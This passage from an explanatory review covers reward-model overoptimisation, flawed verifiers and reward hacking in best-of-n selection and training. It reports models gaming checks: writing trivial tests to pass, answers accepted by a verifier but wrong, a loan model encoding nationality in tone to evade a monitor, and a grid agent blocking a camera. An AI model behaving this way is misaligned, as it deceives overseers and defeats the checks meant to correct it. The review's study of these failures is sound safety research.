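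β fell steadily as the proxy got larger. The generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion because its answers were better to begin with, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. This is mildly reassuring about stronger generators, though it is based on only two sizes.

### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues saw little improvement until a proxy had about 2,000 comparisons to learn from. More data helped after that, but they found no neat formula for how much. Aouad and colleagues have since proposed one. In their theoretical model, gold scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the average gain over an unselected answer is at most

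σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

Both limits arise because the best of m draws from a bell curve lies about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. In this model the data contain no information about any other answers, so no method can use the data to do better than picking the best of those 2pM. Similarly, a budget of K nats allows picking roughly the best of eᴷ answers. The smaller limit applies, so selecting harder than the data support gains nothing. It may also do harm, but the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

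The experimenters tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each proxy chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the experimenters recorded the gain at the best n. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak gain, compared with 80% for a curve in √M and 57% for one in M. The formula also held when noise reversed about a third of the labels, and when a softer rule that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty replaced best-of-n.

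Under the formula, the amount of optimisation that is safe grows only slowly with more data. Taken at face value, with p = 1 and enough KL budget, the formula implies that going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by about 37%. Another tenfold increase, to 3 million, adds about 8%. Doubling the gain available from 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The number of answers worth drawing grows much faster, roughly in proportion to M, but each additional answer adds very little. A developer who wants a much better system will therefore soon gain more from improving the generator than from collecting more comparisons.

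The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the exact formula. A curve in ln M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better than the proposed law. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, whereas real reward models generalise from answers they have seen to answers they haven't. The gold scores did not follow a bell curve on the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, so the law may hold for reasons other than those in the proof.

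### How often a larger n does harm

These experiments used proxies trained specifically for them, often on little data. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline with existing reward models. They used public sets of 32 answers per prompt, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, and tested 65 combinations of task and reward model. Declines were rare and occurred only in programming.

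They also had four reward models choose among up to 256 answers to each of several hundred mathematics problems. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, none showed a statistically reliable decline in accuracy as n grew. When the experimenters left the question out, one reward model's accuracy on the harder problems peaked at n = 4 and fell 6 percentage points by n = 256. The loss largely disappeared when they put a placeholder in the question's place. This suggests that the unfamiliar format caused much of the loss, and that a small change to a verifier's input can create a blind spot.

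Selection is therefore far from always harmful at the values of n that developers commonly use. But a test with 32 answers provides almost no information about selecting the best of 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove that a defect only in the top 0.1% of scores has little effect until n approaches 1,000, so they advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the number of answers tested.

### Unit tests and answer keys

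For tasks with definite answers, experimenters can measure separately whether a generator produces a correct answer and whether a verifier finds it. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one attempt is correct. In *Large Language Monkeys*, a DeepSeek model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt each, and coverage rose to 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%. Those models are now obsolete. The 56% was always an upper limit, because the experiment identified successful attempts using the tests that defined success, which a developer fixing a new bug doesn't have.

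On mathematics problems, where the verifiers did not have the answer key, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct attempt) rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Voting and reward models gained little from the extra attempts, and the best method's accuracy rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The experimenters also read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to a set of easier problems and judged over 90% of it sound. The correct answers were therefore not just lucky guesses, and a better verifier would have had sound reasoning to detect.

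*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) measures how quickly an unreliable checker loses the benefit of having a correct answer among the samples. The experiment drew 32 answers to each of 512 school math problems and randomly reversed a fixed share of an accurate checker's verdicts. A single attempt was right 20.9% of the time, and a majority vote, which needs no checker, 45.5%.

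| Verdicts reversed | Correct after choosing from 32 answers |
|---|---|
| None | 77.2% |
| 10% | 53.1% |
| 30% | 28.7% |
| 50% | 21.1% |

In this experiment, a checker that was right 70% of the time did much worse than a vote. The checker's errors were random, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a checker accepts many wrong answers for the same reason. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tries to recover more of the coverage by combining the scores of many weak verifiers.

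Unit tests also miss errors, which causes the ceiling on accuracy that Stroebl and colleagues measured. Among the programs that passed the ordinary tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. Some had simple faults that the tests did not check for. For example, one program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers. Programs that passed by luck also tended to be less readable, so selection with weak tests can lower code quality in ways that tests do not measure.

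Iyengar later confirmed on three sets of programming problems that ordinary tests pass a larger share of the stronger model's wrong programs, as they did with GPT-4o and Vicuna-7B. This is consistent with the finding about weaker models, because weaker models write more wrong programs. Suppose a weak and a strong model each write 1,000 programs, and every correct program passes. If 900 of the weak model's programs are wrong and 3% of those pass, then 27 of its 127 passing programs are wrong, or 21%. If only 100 of the strong model's programs are wrong but 30% of those pass, then 30 of its 930 passing programs are wrong, or 3%.

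Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people, which left open what would happen with tests written by models. *Verification Trap* (2026) partly answers this question by showing that models wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists when a prompt falsely stated that input lists were sorted. Those tests would expose a program that relies on the false statement. A generator and a verifier that read the same misleading prompt can therefore make the same mistake, and sampling more programs doesn't correct it.

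### A robot arm with a flawed simulator

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, used best-of-n selection to choose the movements of a simulated robot arm. The generator, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, proposes up to 75 short movements at a time. The verifier simulates each one and scores it, giving equal weight to safety and progress on the task. The arm carries out the highest-scoring movement, and the process repeats.

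The experimenters built errors into the verifier's simulator but left the arm's own environment unchanged. In one version, the predicted positions of objects were off by about 10 centimetres. In a second, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in a third, too strongly. The experimenters ran 60 task cases ten times for each type of error and each n, and counted an episode as a safe completion if the arm finished the task without breaking any safety rule.

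| All 60 cases | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| One proposal, no selection | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Best of 75, flawed verifiers (pooled) | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, selection with flawed verifiers still helped, but less than selection with a perfect one, and it cut violations far less. The improvement with flawed verifiers is small enough that it might be due to chance, while the large fall in violations with the perfect verifier is unlikely to be.

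Some groups of tasks did much worse at large n. In the hardest tasks involving safety around people, with the simulated arm responding too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Each percentage is based on 50 episodes, and Khattar and colleagues picked this group after seeing the results because it showed the effect. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, safe completion fell by a similar amount, from 77% to 64%, but another group they had picked showed a weaker effect. These results show that a larger n can make an arm less safe, but they don't establish how often this happens.

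A task with a frying pan fits the definition of reward hacking better than the fall from 82% to 70%, during which the verifier's own predicted score also fell. As n rose from 5 to 75 in the frying pan task, the predicted score of the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their score in an accurate simulation stayed at almost exactly zero.

The most worrying result is that as n rose from 5 to 75, the arm more often chose unsafe movements that the verifier had predicted to be safe. The count increased from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 16 to 42 when it responded too strongly. Rejecting every movement the verifier predicts to be unsafe would not have stopped any of these. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) describes the same problem for text. A safety filter wrongly accepts a few bad answers, and picking the highest-scoring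 accepted answer then makes such answers more common in the output.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

If selection fails mainly on answers unlike those the verifier learned from, a scaffold could lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this approach, which researchers call pessimism. They trained a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network predicts well for familiar kinds of answers and badly for strange ones, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. The scaffold then picks the answer with the highest value of

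reward score − λ × prediction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The small network needs no labels and adds little computation.

They trained it only on answers to school math problems from the GSM8K dataset, then tested it on GSM8K, harder math problems (MATH-500) and a broad set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Dataset | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
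|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On the school problems, the penalty recovered slightly more than the reward model had lost at large n. On the other two datasets, it recovered only about half to three-fifths of the loss. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better there, so the reward model did more harm than good at n = 512. Developers can't rely on the penalty alone, because they would need correct answers to find out that their reward model had become harmful.

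In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The solution also lacked the answer format that the prompt required, so the penalty may have worked partly by detecting bad formatting. The penalty offers less protection against a wrong answer that looks ordinary, like the one that overlooks the word "each" in the problem about Tim's cable bill. It also counts against a correct answer that uses an unusual method, much as a quantiliser gives up rare, excellent plans.

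Yu and colleagues tried three reward models on the school problems, and all three got worse at large n. Gui and colleagues found no reliable decline on the same dataset when they gave their reward models the question. The two experiments used different generators and reward models, and Yu and colleagues sampled up to twice as many answers. A developer therefore has to test their own combination of generator, reward model and n.

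### What a stand-in for true quality can show

A gold reward model can score many more answers than human judges can. Aouad and colleagues had about a million test answers, enough to study the rare ones at the top of a proxy's ranking. They could also change one thing at a time, such as the amount of data, and score the same answers again. This design is well suited to showing how a proxy differs from the gold model used to train it, and whether more data or a larger proxy reduces the gap.

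An experiment scored by a gold reward model can't show where that model is wrong. If the gold model overrates a confident tone, for example, the proxy learns the same preference from its labels, selection favours confident answers, and the experiment records an improvement that people might not see. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models tend to resemble one another, so a proxy's scores may match the gold model's more closely than they would match human judgments. An n that looks safe by the gold score could then be too large by human judgment. Stiennon and colleagues saw the same rise and fall in quality with human judges, so the pattern is not an artefact of using a gold model, but quality may well peak at a different point.

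Answer keys and tests are closer to what people want, but they cover less of it. An answer key for a math problem checks only the final number. Even long test suites miss errors. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests but failed on a newly generated input. If some wrong programs also passed the longer tests that Stroebl and colleagues used, the true ceiling is lower than the one they measured.

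The robot experiment measures outcomes separately from the verifier's score, which shows that even its "perfect" verifier is a stand-in for success on the whole task, because it evaluates only the next five control steps. When Khattar and colleagues chose at random among the movements that a flawed verifier scored highly, instead of always taking the top one, safe completion reached 53.0% in one setting, against 49.8% for the perfect verifier. The difference could be due to chance, but the movement with the best accurate score over five steps is not necessarily the best one for the whole task.

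The generators in the gold-reward and robot experiments had not trained against the verifiers that chose among their proposals, so if a verifier overrated an answer, the generator had not learned to exploit it. Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that models would one day be able to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might then break down.

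## Experiments that steer or train a generator with a verifier's score

Steering and training use a verifier's score to change what the generator writes, whereas best-of-n selection uses it only to choose among finished answers. Both steering and training aim for the same distribution over answers, which has a short formula.

### The generator that a reward model defines

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original generator produces answer y, and let r(y) be the reward model's score for it. For any positive number β, these define a new generator, the score-tilted distribution:

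π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A reward model that can't write a word therefore already specifies a generator, once someone supplies π₀ and β.

A smaller β gives the score more weight. One extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds relative to any other answer by e^(1/β), which is 1.6 when β is 2 and 55 when β is 0.25. Suppose a generator usually solves the problem about Tim's cable bill, but the reward model overrates the wrong answer, 42.

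| Answer | Original probability | Score | Probability with β = 2 | Probability with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 (correct) | 60% | 2 | 53% | 3.5% |
| 42 | 30% | 3 | 44% | 96.5% |
| 26 | 10% | 0 | 3% | under 0.001% |

With β = 2, the correct answer is still the most common one. With β = 0.25, the same scores almost eliminate it.

The tilted distribution is also what reinforcement learning aims at when it includes a KL penalty, as Stiennon and colleagues' training did. Write π* for the tilted distribution. For any generator π,

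average score − β · KL(π from π₀) = β ln Z − β · KL(π from π*).

The left side is the penalised reward. Since Z doesn't depend on π, the right side is highest when the last divergence is zero, which happens only when π is the tilted distribution.

Nobody can compute Z for realistic answers, because it is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹¹ answers of 100 tokens. Reinforcement learning and guided decoding both avoid this sum. Reinforcement learning gradually adjusts the generator's weights, while guided decoding keeps them fixed and applies the tilt one token at a time as the generator writes. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes guided decoding as the inference-time counterpart of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

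### Guiding text as the generator writes it

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, describe how a reward model can steer a generator one token at a time. At each position, the scaffold takes the generator's ten most likely next tokens, appends each to the text so far, and has the reward model score the ten fragments. It divides each score by β and adds the result to the logarithm of that token's original probability. It then converts the totals back into probabilities and samples one token. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the same rule as the general form of such methods.

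Guided decoding is difficult because the reward model has to score unfinished text. To follow the tilted distribution exactly, the scaffold would multiply each token's original probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the generator might finish the answer. A fragment's score should therefore depend on how the answer might end, but a reward model trained only on comparisons of whole answers was never trained to score fragments this way. Rashid and colleagues prove that such a model can fit its training data perfectly and still give fragments arbitrary scores. If it gave every unfinished answer a zero, for example, guided decoding would change nothing until the last token. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) defines the reward for individual tokens this way, as zero until the answer ends.

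Real reward models usually do better than this worst case. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) divided answers to 50 prompts into blocks and compared the score after each block with the final score. The correlation was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third. Early scores were the least reliable, even though early choices most constrain the rest of the answer. The test also appears to compare answers across prompts, which is easier than ranking different continuations of the same prompt.

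One remedy is to have the generator finish the answer before scoring each possible token, but *GenARM* (2024) notes that this takes much more computation. Rashid and colleagues instead trained the reward model on fragments, giving the opening of each preferred answer the same label as the whole. On summaries of Reddit posts, a separate reward model gave average scores of −0.11 to unguided text, 1.57 to text guided by a whole-answer reward model, and 2.36 to text guided by the fragment-trained model. Best-of-ten scored 2.2, significantly lower than fragment-trained guidance, while reinforcement learning scored 2.41, which was not clearly different from it. On dialogue, however, best-of-ten did much better than fragment-trained guidance, at 0.17 against −0.88.

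Training a reward model on fragments also introduces errors. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) points out that preference data usually contain only one or a few continuations of any opening, so a good opening can get a bad label because of a later mistake. The reward model may then prefer openings whose best possible endings are worse. Guided decoding is therefore a rather weak way to use a reward model's judgment, which also limits how reliably it finds the model's blind spots.

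### What scores highest

Sampling shows which high-scoring answers a particular generator produces. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched exhaustively without a generator. They used each of ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant about 128,000 answers for some models and 256,000 for others.

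Many of the top answers were sensible. One model put variants of "love" first, along with "wonder" and "hope", while another from the same developer put "freedom" first. The models differed more in their lowest-scoring answers, which were mainly slurs and words for violence for one model and fragments of computer code for the other. Both also gave very low scores to ordinary words for some minority groups, although the question was positive. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appeared disproportionately in rejected answers when the models were trained to avoid harmful text.

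They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where people had ranked thousands of things and concepts against one another. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the average agreement was 0.29 between a model and people, and 0.55 between two models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". Some disagreement with people is expected, because the website's users weren't a representative sample and saw pictures. But the models' rankings also differed from one another on identical text, so replacing one reward model with another of similar benchmark accuracy can change what a generator learns.

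Most of the models scored common words higher than rare ones, partly because common words tend to be more positive. Some of this preference remained after the researchers adjusted for positivity. In the tilted distribution, both π₀ and the score then favour common words. Christian and colleagues suggest that the models' preference for common words may contribute to the generic style of many chatbots.

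For longer answers, they replaced exhaustive search with a method that uses the reward model's gradients to choose token swaps that raise the score. One of the highest-scoring answers it found to "What is the best thing ever?" included the words "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A generator would hardly ever write this, so it also stays unlikely under the tilted distribution unless its score is high enough to compensate. If a strange answer starts out 10³⁰ times less likely than a good one, it needs a score advantage of 69β to become as likely. That is 69 points when β is 1, but only 3.5 points when β is 0.05.

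This search is good evidence that reward models have errors at the top of their score range, because it is exhaustive for single tokens. But only experiments that train a generator can show whether training would reach those errors.

### When acceptance rises and correctness falls

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training against a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q). If training raises p from 0.6 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 36%, even though the verifier accepts more answers.

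Whether q grows depends on how the generator's weights connect different kinds of answers. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions of change in the weights that most increase the log-probability of correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers. In their idealised model of training, q grows when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The left term is positive if learning to prefer correct answers to rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct answers. The other term is never negative, and it increases with q because common errors contribute more to the reward. Training can therefore reinforce errors more strongly as they become more common.

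In the simplest case, the generator has one adjustable number for each of the three groups, and the condition reduces to q > 1/2. Whichever kind of accepted answer is more common then comes to dominate. In a network, the groups share weights, so the threshold can be lower. In Moya and colleagues' simulations, correctness fell throughout training when 50% of the accepted answers were wrong at the start, and rose throughout when 10% were wrong. When 30% were wrong, it rose and then fell, so early progress didn't show that the verifier was safe to train against.

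They then tested a small language model on replacing digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% wrong answers that the verifier accepted and 40% answers that it rejected. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

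Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can reliably detect this from the training record alone, even with access to every answer, verdict, weight and gradient. Training never uses the answers' true correctness, so the record would look the same if all the accepted answers were right. This result follows almost directly from the definitions. It means that a KL penalty or a closer look at the reward curve can't replace a separate check, but a developer can still read some answers and check them.

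In the experiment, audits supplied the missing information by revealing whether an accepted answer was correct. Training then lowered the probability of the errors found, leaving out any part of the adjustment that would have changed how fast acceptance grew. Because this verifier accepts every correct answer, the probability taken from errors went to correct answers. The model reached 97.2% correctness when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a quarter of them were.

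This case is unusually easy to audit because the experimenters planted one common kind of error that any modest sample would reveal. The formal guarantee assumes that audits cover every accepted error the generator produces, so it is much less informative about an error that appears once in 10,000 answers or one that the auditor also misses.

Such failures also occur without a planted error. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a generator trained against a language-model judge collapsed into giving near-empty answers that the judge accepted.

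### Accurate judges that give poor rewards

A natural response is to train a more accurate judge. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested how well this works for creative writing. They trained a "gold" judge with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges to imitate its verdicts. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in text first.

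Each smaller judge compared pairs of new stories from a generator. After each batch, the researchers updated the generator with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. At intervals, the gold judge compared stories from different stages of training, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

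Training a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters raised its agreement with the gold judge from 60% to 83%. A generator of the same size, trained with the improved judge, rose to a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, this means the gold judge would prefer a story from the peak to one from the end about 85% of the time. A generator trained with the original, less accurate judge ended higher, at 542, but had a lower peak.

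Accuracy on a fixed test did not reliably predict results in other comparisons either. Judges that gave only a verdict were less accurate than reasoning judges at every size, but led to a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge saved at 79% agreement gave better results than a later version at 82%. One possible reason, which Raychev and colleagues did not test, is that training rewarded the judges' final verdicts without checking their reasoning, which could become unreliable on the new kinds of stories the generator learned to write.

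The result doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse as a source of rewards. The two kinds of judge were trained with different methods, and the gold judge gives only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the small verdict-only judges. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred the verdict-only version in 42, about half. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best verdict-only run had the same opening line, a pattern that a judge comparing two stories at a time is unlikely to detect.

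More optimisation pressure sometimes helped. In a test with a verdict-only judge, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002, which loosened the tie to the original generator, roughly tripled the peak rating. Larger judges generally helped, even when larger than the generator. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, however, a generator of the same size peaked at around step 320, while an 8-billion-parameter generator peaked at around step 130. Stronger generators may find a judge's errors sooner, or they may simply learn faster. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

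### Gains on practised questions

A generator can also improve on the questions it trains on without improving on others. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, trained models that answer questions about images. For each question, the model wrote four answers, a Gemini model scored them without seeing the answer key, and DPO trained the model to prefer the highest-scored answer to the lowest.

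On MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, the method raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points on practised questions and by 8.0 on held-out ones. On MMMU, which covers university subjects, it raised accuracy on practised questions by an average of 3.52 points across six combinations of model and verifier, but lowered it by 1.42 points on held-out questions. A developer who had validated the verifier on MathVista and then measured accuracy only on the practised MMMU questions would have missed the drop on held-out questions.

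The verifier only partly explains why the gains didn't transfer to held-out questions. When Lin used the answer key to order the MMMU answers correctly, the models gained 6.67 points on practised questions but only 0.80 on held-out ones, so most of what they learned didn't carry over even with perfect labels. The evidence that training with a verifier made held-out performance worse than no training is much weaker. The test had only 200 questions, and two of the six combinations improved. In repeated runs with one of the models, accuracy fell by about one point with one verifier and was unchanged with the other.

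Lin's remedy is to train only on pairs in which the verifier gives the preferred answer a high absolute score. A wide gap between the two scores is not enough, because the rejected answer may just be terrible. For one combination, keeping the 40% of pairs whose preferred answers scored highest raised the share of preferred answers that were correct from 52% to 87%. Keeping the pairs with the widest gaps instead lowered it to 47%.

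With this filter, the models gained an average of 0.98 points on held-out questions and did better than with unfiltered training in all six combinations. The gain is modest, but the filter needs no labels. It relies on the verifier being most accurate when it is most confident, so it would fail for a verifier that gives its highest scores to answers it misjudges.

### A verifier that keeps up with the generator

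DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had more success by retraining the verifier as the generator improved. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., November 2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Rewarding correct final answers is little use for proofs because many have no final number.

The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians score a sample. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors or omissions 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one 0. They trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict the score, with a reward of

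1 − |predicted score − expert's score|.

A verifier rewarded for predicting a proof's score can correctly predict 0, invent a fault to justify it, and still get the full reward. The researchers therefore trained a second checker, a meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality score of its criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in predicting proof scores. However, the meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, and training had rewarded the verifier for earning high ratings from it, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the criticisms got better.

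The generator started from the verifier's weights. Before this training, a generator asked to write a proof and assess it in the same response tended to call its work correct, even when the separate verifier easily found faults. The new training therefore rewarded the proof and the self-assessment together:

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the predicted score) × (quality of the self-assessment).

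If a proof is fatally flawed, the generator earns 0.24 for admitting this with a sound explanation and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The generator therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers. If it can't fix them, it earns more by admitting them. This incentive depends on the verifier's accuracy, however, because the generator earns full marks for claiming that a flawed proof is perfect if the verifier accepts the proof.

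To keep finding new faults, the researchers retrained the verifier on proofs from the improved generator. They ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. If enough confirmed criticisms gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. If the meta-verifier confirmed no faults, they labelled the proof correct. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely, after checks showed that they agreed well with expert judgments. Retraining partly addresses the weakness of verifiers that learn only from an earlier generator's mistakes. It can't correct a fault that every run misses, because the proof enters the training data as correct.

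Human experts graded the final system's best proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit for another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human participant scored 90. For the hardest problems, the system kept a pool of proofs and revised them for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if a proof passed 64 separate checks. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all the checks.

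These grades are the best evidence in this area that heavy optimisation against a learned verifier can produce real quality, because the graders took no part in the optimisation. But they cover only 24 problems from the three contests, and they combine the effects of training with those of a very large search. Mathematics also suits the method, since a reported fault in a proof is usually easier to confirm than to find. In a plan for a company or a laboratory, people may still dispute a fault after someone has pointed it out.

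### Rewarding one step at a time

A better verifier doesn't help much if the generator can influence what the verifier sees. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address tasks with several steps, where an early action can make a later evaluation easier to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action a in situation s for

immediate reward for a + expected rewards for all later steps.

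If weakening the evaluation early on leads to higher rewards later, training strengthens the habit. MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

immediate reward for a + overseer's approval of a.

The overseer may approve of an action because it should be useful in the distant future, such as ten steps later, but the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. The idea resembles Christiano's approval-directed agents, but here approval is used as a training signal.

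In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It received one reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the problem, and another if its program passed them. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed them but failed a better set of tests. A training method called MONA used the same rewards but did not pass the program's reward back to the test-writing step. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better programs.

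In a loan experiment, the model first rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, under a monitor that penalised any mention of it, and then made a decision using only the rewritten text. The researchers had arranged the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model's decisions were too accurate to come from the permitted information, yet it received almost no penalties because it had learned to convey nationality through tone. For example, it described a Welsh applicant's finances as sound but stressed how little money an otherwise identical English applicant had left over. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's accuracy dropped sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected, and it did about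 as well as possible without knowing nationality.

The third experiment was a simple grid in which an agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes into the hole, but the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to look further ahead to finish the task. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons were long enough to finish the task but too short to make cheating worthwhile.

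Farquhar and colleagues also found that a change in the feedback could undo MONA's benefit. In the loan task, they gave the rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model and used how well its decision turned out as feedback, in place of the overseer's opinion. The trained model again learned to hide nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to it. Feedback based on results had restored the incentive that MONA removed, even though such feedback often looks more objective than someone's opinion.

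MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. It can also gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. MONA therefore still depends on how well the overseer can verify each step, and developers need to keep steps small enough to judge accurately.

MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. They proposed MONA for systems whose plans people can no longer follow, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they thought better monitoring was enough. Their experiments support the mechanism well, because the comparisons in the language-model tasks used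 identical rewards and several repeated runs. But those tasks had only two steps, so the results are weaker evidence about an agent that takes hundreds of actions and could cheat in ways nobody anticipated.

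## Experiments on revising answers with critiques

In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tested the revision loop, in which a generator rewrites its draft using a critic's feedback. The loop ran for up to 20 rounds and ended early if the critic accepted a draft.

### One problem through the loop

In one of their problems, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The task is to find the sequence's limit, rounded down. A generator took the plain average of the first 2020 numbers and answered 1010. An untrained critic accepted this, which would make the wrong answer final in the loop. A critic that Wu and Raghunathan had trained rejected the answer, explaining that the repeated averaging leads to a different limit.

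This feedback doesn't contain the right answer, but it does identify the faulty step. For its next draft, a generator could try a smaller case. A sequence that starts with 1 and 2 continues with 1.5, 1.75 and 1.625, and approaches 1.67 instead of 1.5. Later starting numbers count for more because they enter more of the averages. The correct method weights each starting number by its position:

(1×1 + 2×2 + … + 2020×2020) / (1 + 2 + … + 2020) = 1347.

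The loop stops if the critic accepts the draft. If the critic wrongly rejects it, the generator has to revise a correct answer and may make it wrong.

### How a critique differs from a score

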